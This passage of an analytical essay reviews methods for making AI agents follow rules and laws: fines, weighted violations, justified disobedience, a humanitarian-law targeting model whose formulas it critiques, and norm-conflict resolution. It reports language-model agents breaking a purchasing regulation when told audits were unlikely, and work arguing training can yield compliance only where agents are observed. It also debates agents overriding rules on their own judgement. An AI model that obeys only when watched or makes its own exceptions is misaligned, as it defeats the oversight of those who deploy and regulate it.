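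In one example, an agent proposes plans to earthquake responders. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. There is a penalty of 5 for building a shelter within three time units of a shock, and of 10 for failing to stop the water supply for two time units after someone detects poison. If stopping the water would make it impossible to run the hospital, a plan that keeps the water flowing and achieves both goals scores 25 + 18 − 10 = 33, while a plan that stops the water and achieves only the camp scores 18. The agent therefore recommends distributing poisoned water. The formula has worked as designed, but the penalty of 10 was far too low, and the proof of correctness does not guard against that.

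The method always returns an answer, and it predicts how self-interested agents from other companies will behave, which helps anyone designing penalties for a marketplace. It also suits some contracts, since a customer has little reason to complain if the robot's owner compensates them in full for a late parcel. A traffic fine, however, goes to the state and not to the pedestrian whom the robot hits. The official penalty can also be a poor measure of the harm. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2025), the penalty for ignoring a traffic sign under British law is £100 and three points on the driver's licence, but a robot has no licence, so there is no obvious way to count the points.

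Mentioning a fine can make a language model less likely to follow a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant and told them that a regulation required certified vendors. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. With no fine mentioned, eleven models complied every time or nearly every time, and the twelfth in 83% of trials. The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the same as the saving, so the expected fine was smaller than the gain. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, while five models still complied every time. A builder who relies on a model to follow a rule should be careful about putting the penalty in the prompt, and should test the particular model.

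A more basic problem is that no fine deters when the probability of detection, *p*, is zero, so an agent that reasons this way obeys only where it might be caught. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) similarly argues that because rewards in training depend only on the behaviour that trainers score, training can favour a policy that complies only in that behaviour.

### The smallest weighted violation

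Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, also give rules numerical weights, but do not add them to the agent's gains. Each norm is a formula in linear temporal logic with a weight *w*. At every time step, the agent either keeps a norm or suspends it, and suspending it costs *w*. The total cost is

Viol = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ(*t*),

where *s*ᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the agent suspends norm *i* at time *t* and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost. Its other goals matter only in choosing among the actions that achieve this.

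The method was tested on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with two rooms and one person. The robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), do not injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000), and do not talk to people who are speaking (5). The discount factor is 0.99.

In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It can't always satisfy it, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. A method that only maximised the probability of full compliance would be useless here, since that probability is zero for every policy. The robot instead suspends the norm now and then to recharge, and so avoids suspending it for ever. The other three scenarios involve conflicts between norms:

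| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Rejected option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | Waits for it to dry | 2.97 | Vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | Vacuums it and is damaged | 200 | Leave it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone in the other room | Interrupts the call, then leaves the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

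The 5,001 comes from the cleaning norm (1) plus a 12.5% chance that the person walks in and is hurt (0.125 × 40,000). In the last row, the penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still on the phone with probability 0.8. The penalty for leaving the glass on the floor forever is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

In that last calculation, the permanent mess carries a small penalty only because the formula discounts the future. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for the mess would be 200, the total for warning the person would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. The robot's duties therefore depend on a technical setting that keeps the sum finite. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less.

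Suppose the delivery robot's shortcut counts as a violation of 20 and each day of delay as a violation of 5. When the road is open, the total violation can be zero, so the robot takes the road. The method gives the same result as a legal filter whenever the agent is certain to have a lawful option. When the tree falls and the delay is one day, waiting adds only 5, so the robot waits. But if the council needs five days to clear the road, waiting adds about 25, so the robot takes the shortcut on the first day. It would never do this under a strict ranking of traffic law above the contract. Whether allowing it is a fault depends on the rules involved. Five late parcels may well outweigh one brief detour, but no number of late parcels should outweigh an injured pedestrian.

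The evidence for the method is thin. The four scenarios are a proof of concept with hand-picked weights, and the robot is given the exact probability of every event. The time and memory required also grow exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm doubles the robot's options by letting it keep or suspend that norm. Twenty norms multiply the options by about a million. A data exchange with hundreds of rules would need a way to find the few that matter in each situation.

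### Should an agent be able to break a rule?

Suppose that the road is blocked and the parcel contains medicine that a patient needs within the hour. Many people would now want the robot to take the shortcut. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey, because rules that cover every situation exactly are possible only in small, controlled environments. They distinguish four kinds of intentional violation, each with its own response:

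- **Direct violation.** A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time. The institution imposes a sanction and checks its monitoring.
- **Justified exception.** The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency. The institution waives the sanction.
- **Civil disobedience.** An agent breaks a rule openly in order to change it and accepts the penalty. The institution imposes the sanction but also records the protest for those who can reform the rule.
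- **Trolling.** A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter. The institution imposes a sanction and ignores the case when it considers reforms.

The institution keeps its norms separate from its enforcement policy, so a waiver cancels the penalty but leaves the breach on record. A builder can copy this in a normative advisor by storing the violation and the waiver as separate facts.

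To decide whether to disobey, the agent compares its options in pairs. The justifying weight JW(*a* ∥ *b*) measures how strongly its reasons support *a* rather than *b*, and the requiring weight RW(*a* ∥ *b*) how strongly they count against choosing *b*. Then

- *a* is acceptable against *b* if JW(*a* ∥ *b*) ≥ RW(*b* ∥ *a*);
- *a* is required against *b* if RW(*a* ∥ *b*) > JW(*b* ∥ *a*).

In the worked example, an agent considers posting banned images on a social network to promote breast-cancer checks. When weighed against obedience, open protest is acceptable by 8 points to 3, and also required by 5 to 4. If the agent gave one more point to the harm of being banned, protest would no longer be required. Slavkovik and colleagues chose conceptual analysis over an experiment, so it is not yet known whether real agents could assign such weights sensibly.

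*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition. Its agents, which run on language models in a simulated town, score the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100 based on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would help, and whether any lawful alternative exists. If the score is below a threshold, the agent must comply, however large the benefit. During a fire, agents cross against a red light but do not take an unattended bicycle. The medicine could pass these tests, but the ordinary late parcel would fail. Each agent's threshold depends on its personality, which is a weakness for legal use because a daring agent is held to a looser standard than a cautious one. Another weakness is that human evaluators rated the behaviour for plausibility rather than lawfulness.

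The opposing view is that legal compliance should stand above an agent's other objectives. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* that agents as competent as human experts could commit crimes and other legal wrongs, and that lawless agents would threaten life, liberty and the rule of law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that before a government gives agents any of its power, it must verify that they will obey the law even when instructed not to. The law would also have to apply to the agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical assessment, that the proposal gives agents legal duties without the full rights of legal persons.

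There are practical reasons for strictness too. A company can run the same program in thousands of robots, so one mistaken justification can lead to thousands of violations. Justifications are also easy to produce. In the purchasing experiments by Okamoto and colleagues, the models' stated reasoning included the rule and a reason for breaking it in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. An agent that may break a rule for a good reason also gives everyone who talks to it a motive to supply one, and pressure from managers and employees led to many of the violations.

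The two sides disagree less than it seems. One of the most persuasive examples from Slavkovik and colleagues is a robot guide dog that refuses to go forward because a car is running a red light. The dog disobeys its user but breaks no traffic law, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also demand refusal when an instruction is unlawful. The law also has exceptions, such as defences for emergencies. If the coder includes them, a strictly compliant robot may be able to deliver the medicine.

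Some emergencies will not be on the list of legal exceptions. For a delivery robot, the better design is a filter that encodes the listed exceptions, a ranking of violations for cases where the filter returns no action, and a call to a human operator in an unlisted emergency. The robot will sometimes do harm by waiting for an answer, but this is easier to accept than a fleet of robots that make their own exceptions. No operator can answer in time for a machine that has to react within a second, so its builder has to give it some discretion in advance, with tests like those in *PAVE* and a threshold that is the same for every unit.

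### Who should set the weights

The robot's owner can decide how much a fast delivery is worth, but should not set the weight of a traffic violation, because the owner profits when that weight is low. For public law, a regulator should set the weights, or at least a lawyer independent of the owner's sales department. The parties to a contract can agree on the weight of its terms. When two laws conflict, the law's own priority rules should determine which one prevails.

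Whoever sets the weights should check the trade-offs they imply. In the vacuum-cleaning experiments, injury has a weight of 40,000 and damage to the robot has a weight of 200. The robot will therefore accept a one-off injury risk of up to 1 in 200 (200 / 40,000) to avoid one unit of damage to itself. Few people who approved the weight of 40,000 would approve that trade-off. Overlapping rules need the same check, because if a coder splits one prohibition into two and gives each the original weight, the penalty for a single act doubles.

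A wrong weight usually makes no difference on ordinary days. While the road is open, the delivery robot takes it whether the penalty for a traffic violation is 20 or 0.2, so months without a violation don't show that the weight is right. The error appears when the tree blocks the road. If the weight is too low, the robot takes the shortcut to avoid delivering a parcel slightly late. If it is too high, the robot sits at the depot for weeks or makes long detours to avoid a negligible risk. A tester should therefore block the road on purpose, vary the length of the delay and note when the robot switches to the shortcut. With the weights above, that happens between the fourth and fifth day, and a regulator can judge whether that is too soon without understanding discount factors.

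## A worked case: targeting decisions under humanitarian law

A legal filter keeps the law separate from the agent's preferences. This is harder when the law itself requires the agent to weigh one thing against another, as the rules for armed conflict (international humanitarian law) often do. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), anyone carrying out an attack must distinguish military objectives from civilians, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

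In *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), Tomasz Zurek, Mohajeri Parizi, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers turned part of this law into a program for a simulated drone. Mohajeri Parizi's thesis describes the program in more detail but leaves aside the moral objections to such weapons. A normative advisor tests each possible attack, and the drone ranks those that pass.

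### Three legal tests

An option *d* combines a target with a type of missile. The model gives each option two scores between −1 and 1. MA(*d*) is the expected military advantage, and CIV(*d*) represents the well-being of civilians, which falls as the expected harm to them rises. Someone must fix in advance a coefficient *p* that sets the acceptable relation between the two.

The tests come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

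- **Proportionality:** MA(*d*) ≤ *p* · CIV(*d*).
- **Least harm:** no other option has the same MA and a higher CIV. This encodes a rule for choosing between targets that offer a similar advantage.
- **Minimisation:** no other option has a higher product MA · CIV. This encodes the duty to keep incidental harm to civilians as low as feasible.

An option is lawful if it passes all three tests. If several options are lawful, a preference rule selects the one with the highest MA. The model has no test for distinction. Its scenario assumes that the drone can recognise civilians and soldiers and has a negligible risk of hitting the wrong target.

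### Four simulated districts

In the scenario, an army wants to capture a city whose smart sensors report the army's movements to the defenders. In each district, the drone can attack a data centre or one of two relay stations, and destroying any one of them cuts off the district's data. It can use a heavy or a light missile, which makes six options per district. A light missile achieves little against a target inside a building.

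The thesis sets *p* to 1, so an attack is proportionate if its MA does not exceed its CIV. The table gives the results of the three tests on the published scores. P marks a failure of proportionality, L of least harm and M of minimisation.

| Option | Target and missile | Civilian deaths | MA | CIV | MA · CIV | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Relay 1, roof, heavy | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | P, L, M |
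| A2 | Relay 1, roof, light | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | M |
| A3 | Relay 2, field, heavy | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | L, M |
| **A4** | Relay 2, field, light | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | none |
| A5 | Data centre, building, heavy | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | P, L, M |
| A6 | Data centre, building, light | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | M |
| B1 | Relay 1, roof, heavy | 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | P, L, M |
| B2 | Relay 1, roof, light | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | P |
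| B3 | Relay 2, building, heavy | 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | P, L, M |
| B4 | Relay 2, building, light | 2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | M |
| B5 | Data centre, building, heavy | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | P, M |
| B6 | Data centre, building, light | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | L, M |
| C1 | Relay 1, field, heavy | 5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | L, M |
| **C2** | Relay 1, field, light | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | none |
| C3 | Relay 2, building, heavy | 15 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | P, M |
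| C4 | Relay 2, building, light | 2 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | M |
| C5 | Data centre, building, heavy | 150 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | P, M |
| C6 | Data centre, building, light | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | L, M |
| D1 | Relay 1, roof, heavy | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | P, L, M |
| **D2** | Relay 1, roof, light | 4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.45 | none |
| D3 | Relay 2, field, heavy | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | L, M |
| **D4** | Relay 2, field, light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | none |
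| D5 | Data centre, building, heavy | 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | P, L, M |
| D6 | Data centre, building, light | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | M |

The drone has one lawful attack available in district A and none in district B, so it does not fire in B. Holding fire breaks none of these three rules, which gives the drone a safe default that the delivery robot at the blocked road lacked. In district C, hitting the data centre with the heavy missile would kill the enemy's president, 50 soldiers and 150 civilians. That strike fails two tests, so the drone attacks a relay station in a field instead.

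District D has two lawful options, D2 and D4. The drone prefers D2, although D2 has four expected civilian deaths and D4 has one. Either attack would cut off the data, but D2 has the higher military advantage (MA) because five enemy soldiers are near the target.

A lawyer could object that the two advantages are similar, in which case Article 57(3) requires the attack that endangers civilians least. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, an earlier paper by Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, used approximate equality in this test, but the thesis requires identical scores. If scores 0.1 apart counted as similar, D4 would be the only lawful option in district D, and the results for the other districts would not change.

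The preference rule rarely affects the decision in this model. Only options with the highest product pass the minimisation test, so the drone has a choice only when two or more options tie exactly for the highest product. Even the tie between D2 and D4 in district D depends on how the computer stores decimals. Standard double-precision arithmetic gives 0.44999999999999996 for D2 and 0.45 for D4, which would make D2 unlawful. The thesis reports both as lawful, so its program presumably handles the numbers differently.

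### Errors in the formulas

Option B4 is proportionate and passes the least-harm test. It fails minimisation because B1, B2, B3 and B5 have higher products, but all four are disproportionate. The drone therefore rejects B4 by comparing it with attacks that it is not allowed to carry out.

One repair is to compare only proportionate options. B4 would then pass, since its product of 0.03 is higher than B6's 0.025, but the drone would be allowed to kill two civilians with a missile that barely damages the target. *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) includes a further test that rejects attacks falling short of the commander's goals, even if they are proportionate. A minimum MA of 0.1, for example, would exclude B4 again.

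The conflict in district B has a deeper cause. The proportionality formula runs in the wrong direction, because an attack becomes harder to justify as its military advantage rises. B2 fails with an MA of 0.5 and a CIV of 0.4, but it would pass if the relay station were less important and its MA were only 0.4. Under the law, a greater advantage can justify more incidental harm. The earlier formula by Kwik and colleagues gets this right:

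IH(*d*) / MA(*d*) ≤ *p*,

where IH is the incidental harm. The thesis defines CIV as 1/IH. Substituting this into the earlier formula gives

MA(*d*) · CIV(*d*) ≥ 1/*p*.

The correct test therefore sets a minimum for the same product that the minimisation test maximises. If any option reaches that minimum, the option with the highest product does too, so the conflict in district B cannot arise. The value of *p* has to change, because with *p* = 1 no option in the table would pass. If *p* is at least 2.5 and less than 5, all four districts have the same lawful options as in the thesis. The 2023 article repeats the reversed formula.

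The least-harm test never changes the result, because if two options have the same positive MA, the one with the lower CIV also has the lower product and so already fails minimisation. The test would matter if minimisation compared only different ways of attacking the same target, which is closer to how Kwik and colleagues describe that duty. A2 would then also be lawful, and the preference rule would be needed to choose between the lawful options in district A.

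The definitions allow negative scores, which lead to a stranger result. Suppose an attack has an MA of −0.9 and a CIV of −0.6. It passes proportionality because −0.9 is less than −0.6, and its product is +0.54, higher than any in the table. So it would be the only lawful option in every district, although it would set back the drone's own side and harm civilians. This never happens in the simulation, which uses only positive scores, but a builder should exclude negative ones explicitly.

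### Errors in the code

Mohajeri Parizi first wrote the rules in eFLINT, but they ran too slowly, so he rewrote them in Prolog. The thesis gives no timings. The drone's own program did not have to change when he rewrote the rules, which supports the case for a separate advisor.

The printed Prolog excerpt contains an error in the proportionality rule, which ends with these lines:

```
PEVCIV is EVCIV * Prp &&
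EVMA =< EVCIV.
```

The first line multiplies CIV by the coefficient, but the second compares MA with the original CIV. The last variable in the second line should be `PEVCIV`. The two values are the same when *p* = 1, so the mistake doesn't change the result for any of the four districts. If a commander made the rule stricter by setting *p* to 0.7, D2 should fail, because 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, which is less than its MA of 0.6. The printed code would still pass it, and the drone would choose it over D4. The eFLINT version uses the coefficient correctly, so running both versions with a second value of *p* would have revealed the error.

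The printed Prolog plans also recheck only the option whose data has just changed, although each option's legality depends on the others. If the drone reports the options in district A one by one, A2 and A3 both pass when they arrive, and the printed plans don't withdraw those answers when A4 makes them wrong. A3 and A4 have the same MA, so the drone might use the heavy missile, with five expected civilian deaths, instead of the light one, with two. The thesis reports the correct result for this district, so the full program may avoid the problem. eFLINT avoids it by updating every conclusion each time data changes, which is partly why it is slow.

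### Estimating the scores

Mohajeri Parizi concludes that the main difficulty is not the legal reasoning but the evaluation of the options, which means producing the MA and CIV scores. Zurek and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The reversed formula suggests that they underestimate the legal part, but estimating the scores is certainly harder. Zurek and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

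1. Use intelligence about the situation to list the possible attacks.
2. Predict the possible results of each attack and their probabilities.
3. Score each result for military advantage and civilian well-being.
4. Average the scores, weighted by the probabilities.

They suggest two methods for the third step. An engineer can write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings, as in some existing systems. Or people can score many sample results, and a machine-learning program can learn to predict their scores.

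Both methods need a common scale, and the law does not provide one. As Zurek and colleagues observe, every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. It is less clear whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether it is worse to destroy a museum full of art or a hotel with civilians inside. The law allows for such disagreement because its standard is how a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances would value the advantage and the harm. Two reasonable commanders can therefore lawfully reach opposite decisions. A program that returns a single number hides this disagreement, and the legal tests then use the number as if it were exact.

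In District D, a change of 0.01 in D4's CIV, in either direction, determines whether the drone chooses the attack with four expected deaths or the attack with one. If the CIV were 0.89 instead of 0.90, only D2 would be lawful, and if it were 0.91, only D4 would be.

The published scores also depart from the thesis's own definition of CIV as the reciprocal of harm. Neither D2 nor D4 damages a civilian building, so deaths are the only harm. If harm is the number of deaths, the products are 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 for D2 and 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 for D4, so D4 scores much higher. The published CIV scores of 0.75 and 0.9 make four deaths look only slightly worse than one. Mohajeri Parizi based the scores on the numbers of civilians and buildings, then rounded them and added a random adjustment. Such scores are adequate for demonstrating a program, but they provide no evidence that anyone can estimate these values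 in a real conflict. The thesis leaves open whether a program could learn to do so.

### Can a program apply humanitarian law?

Kwik and colleagues argue that it could, in principle. Commanders already follow a targeting procedure with legal tests at particular stages, and a program can follow the same steps. The law does not require commanders to explain exactly how they weigh advantage against harm, so Kwik and colleagues accept estimates from an opaque machine-learning system as long as the legal tests are explicit. Mohajeri Parizi cites scholars who go further and expect well-functioning military AI to increase respect for the law. Maathuis (2026) takes a similarly quantitative approach and divides the proportionality assessment into measuring collateral damage and evaluating military advantage.

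Critics doubt that such rules can be reduced to calculations. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies three obstacles for a machine following the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them requires reasoning about the whole situation. A more ordinary problem is that even experts can encode rules incorrectly. Specialists in law and computing published this model, and its errors include the reversal of one of its three rules.

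Some of the researchers who build these models share the doubts. The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced a computational model of proportionality by Taylor Woodcock, Zurek, van Engers and Magdalena Pacholska. In the Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*, Woodcock questions how AI that learns from data could make such a contextual, value-laden assessment. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik, 2026) lists the difficulty of translating abstract legal norms into concrete specifications among developers' main problems. Legality also depends on where a weapon is used. Kwik asks whether a system that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers would be unlawful in a desert.

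Leaving the final decision to a human answers only some of these objections. Zurek and colleagues allow for a commander to use the proportionality test as an adviser while remaining legally responsible. However, Woodcock warns that a program's recommendation can itself compromise the commander's judgement. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, similarly argues that over-reliance on computational models could displace the judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. In this case, a commander who sees D2 labelled "lawful" may not ask why D4 would not suffice.

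The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first published in October 2025, states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process. Better formulas would therefore not resolve the ICRC's objection. An essay on the ICRC's blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), adds that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what is being decided, a criticism that applies directly to the coefficient *p*. United States policy is less strict. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

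The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others to places without civilians or civilian objects. Every option in the table has at least one expected civilian death, so these limits would keep the drone out of all four districts. Kwik and colleagues point out that a commander can skip the proportionality and minimisation tests in places without civilians, because there is no civilian harm to weigh.

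States have not agreed on such limits. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier.

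## Resolving conflicts between the rules themselves

The drone could always hold fire because no rule required it to attack. If one rule requires an act that another forbids, doing nothing is a breach as well. Suppose that a statute obliges an online shop to keep its invoices for seven years. Whether another rule contradicts it depends on which acts the two rules cover. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, distinguish three types of conflict on this basis:

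- **Direct conflict.** The other rule forbids keeping invoices for more than two years. Both rules cover the same acts.
- **Indirect conflict.** The other rule forbids keeping any customer record for more than two years. An invoice is one kind of customer record, so the ban covers everything that the duty covers and more.
- **Partial overlap.** The other rule forbids keeping any document with a home address for more than two years. Some invoices contain no address, and some documents with an address are not invoices.

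A program can find the indirect conflict only if it has been given the fact that an invoice is a customer record. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to move between two places but forbidden to fly, when flying is the only way to move between them. Their program uses a list of such links between actions, which the coder has to supply. It also tracks duties that one agent delegates to another, since a duty that caused no conflict for a lieutenant may conflict with a ban on the sergeant who receives it.

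Two duties can conflict even when nothing is prohibited. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes a shop assistant who must answer the phone at once and also serve customers at the till. The definition used by Vasconcelos and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires one of the conflicting norms to be a prohibition.

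Some overlaps between rules are harmless. As Olson and colleagues point out, someone who must cook but may not cook vegetables can cook something else. Similarly, the delivery robot's duty to deliver conflicts with the ban on entering the pedestrian zone only when a tree blocks the road.

### Three priority principles

Lawyers have three traditional principles for deciding which of two conflicting rules prevails. A coder can turn each of them into a comparison:

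| Principle | What the program compares | When it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Higher source (*lex superior*) | The rank of the bodies that issued the rules | Both bodies have the same rank |
| More specific rule (*lex specialis*) | Whether one rule covers only part of what the other covers | The rules overlap partially or cover the same acts |
| Later rule (*lex posterior*) | The dates of the rules | Both rules have the same date |

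Suppose the same parliament passed the shop's duty to keep invoices in 2015 and the ban on keeping customer records in 2024. The higher-source principle can't resolve the conflict because both rules have the same source. The shop keeps its invoices under the specificity principle, since the duty is more specific than the ban, but deletes them under the later-rule principle.

The program therefore needs an order among the principles as well. In Prolog, where `\+` means "not", it could look like this:

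```
beats(R, S) :- higher(R, S).
beats(R, S) :- equal_rank(R, S), narrower(R, S).
beats(R, S) :- equal_rank(R, S), \+ narrower(R, S),
               \+ narrower(S, R), later(R, S).
```

The shop now keeps its invoices. This order is common in legal practice, but a legislature sometimes intends a new general statute to remove the old exceptions, so a lawyer should confirm the result. In defeasible deontic logic, each result becomes an entry in the superiority relation.

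Olson and colleagues consider the principle of the more specific rule a distraction. In their calculus, it either settles a case with no real conflict, such as the cooking example, or agrees with the later-rule principle. When the two principles disagree, the later rule prevails. For example, if your sister tells you that you must help cook vegetables on Monday, and later that you cannot cook vegetables in the morning, the ban applies on Monday morning. This makes sense when one person changes her mind. In the case of the two statutes, however, the calculus would require the shop to delete its invoices, because it resolves conflicts only by the order in which the rules appeared. It also does not rank sources, and Olson and colleagues leave combining the norms of different people and institutions for future work.

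Comparing rules in pairs can also produce a cycle. Suppose rule A dates from 2010 and is narrower than rule B from 2020, while rule C from 2015 partially overlaps both. If all three conflict with one another over the same document, A beats B because it is narrower, B beats C because it is later, and C beats A because it is later. Each rule loses to another, so the comparisons don't determine which one the program should follow.

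### Narrowing a rule

A priority does not have to cancel the losing rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues "curtail" it, which means that they remove only the part that overlaps with the other rule. If the losing rule has the set of conditions Γ and the winning rule has the conditions *c*₁ to *c*ₘ, the program replaces the losing rule with *m* narrower ones:

Γ ∪ {¬*c*₁}, Γ ∪ {¬*c*₂}, …, Γ ∪ {¬*c*ₘ}.

Each new rule applies only where one of the winning rule's conditions fails. In the paper's example, an agent places a sensor at position (X, Y) on a grid.

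1. The agent must place the sensor where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 5 ≤ Y ≤ 45. It must not place the sensor where 5 ≤ X ≤ 60 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40.
2. The two areas overlap where 10 ≤ X ≤ 50 and 15 ≤ Y ≤ 40. (The paper misprints the upper limit for X as 60.)
3. The duty prevails, so the program adds the opposite of each of its four conditions to the ban: X < 10, X > 50, Y < 5 or Y > 45.
4. The last two are impossible because the ban applies only where Y is between 15 and 40. The program discards them.
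5. Two smaller bans remain. One covers 5 ≤ X < 10 and the other 50 < X ≤ 60, both with Y between 15 and 40.

The duty and the ban in this example do not really conflict. Under the paper's test of compliance, a single act within the scope of a duty fulfils it, so the agent could have complied with both rules by placing the sensor at (20, 10), outside the forbidden area. A builder should therefore check for a lawful way to fulfil the duty before weakening a ban.

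A policy determines which rule the program narrows. The policy for the later-rule principle narrows the rule with the earlier date. The policy for the higher-source principle compares the roles of the authorities behind the rules, such as commander, lieutenant, sergeant and soldier. If no policy applies, the program narrows the new rule. This default always produces an answer, but it favours older rules, so a builder who forgets to add a policy gets the opposite of the later-rule principle.

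For the shop, the method would preserve the duty to keep invoices and narrow the ban to all other customer records. If parliament later repeals the duty, the ban should cover invoices again. To do this, the program returns to its state before it adopted the duty and re-adds the later rules in order.

The main weakness is computing time. A new rule that conflicts with *n* existing rules, each with *c* conditions, can break into *c*ⁿ pieces. Ten rules with four conditions each could produce more than a million pieces. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. They suggest limiting the number of pieces, but a program that reaches the limit would stop without an answer.

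### Choosing a coherent set of norms

Criado, Black and Luck, in *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, object to any fixed order of norms. A designer can't foresee every situation, and a comparison of two norms does not show which subset to follow when many norms conflict at once. Their example is a program that assigns a university's web pages to a slow or a fast server. Four norms apply at the same time, each with an importance between 0 and 1:

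- The program must use the server that is not under maintenance, which is currently the fast one (1).
- It must not use either server during a security threat (0.8).
- It must not use the fast server, which is for important pages (0.6).
- It may use the fast server for an academic's page when the slow one is overloaded (0.3).

Ranking the rules in a fixed order of importance would put the page on the fast server during an attack. The coherence method instead uses the kind of graph described earlier for the normative BDI architecture, in which norms, beliefs and desires support or oppose one another. Here the duty and the permission support each other, the two bans support each other, and each ban opposes both the duty and the permission.

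The weights of the connections depend partly on how certain the agent is. If two beliefs with certainties *b*₁ and *b*₂ together activate a norm, and *e* measures how easy the norm is to comply with, the connection between the beliefs has the weight

max(0, *e* + max(0, *b*₁ + *b*₂ − 1) − 1) / 3.

Suppose the program is certain that the duty is addressed to it (1), fairly sure that the slow server is under maintenance (0.9), and able to comply easily (1). The weight is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3. If the program is only half sure about the maintenance, the weight falls to about 0.17. A norm that rests on a doubtful fact thus receives less support, which a fixed order cannot express. But the weight also falls when a norm is hard to comply with, which is a poor criterion for law, because a tax is no less binding when it is hard to pay.

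Swapping the accepted and rejected groups doesn't change the total weight of the satisfied connections, so the program also needs a way to choose which group to accept. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose theory the method follows, gives obvious propositions some acceptability of their own.

Finding the division with the highest total is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Twenty items can be divided in more than a million ways. One approximate method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible total, but its division may differ from the best one in which norms are accepted. Two divisions can also tie, and then coherence alone does not settle the conflict.

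### Argumentation and graph colouring

Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a graph in which arguments attack one another. In the standard theory, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set strikes back at every outside attacker. Joyce's dissertation, which reappeared online in 2025, treats each norm as an argument and each conflict as a mutual attack. The method then works as follows:

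1. Draw a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict.
2. Colour the points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The norms of any one colour are then free of conflict.
3. Score each colour, for example by counting how often its norms win against a conflicting norm under one of the lawyers' principles.
4. Adopt the norms of the colour with the highest score and drop the rest.

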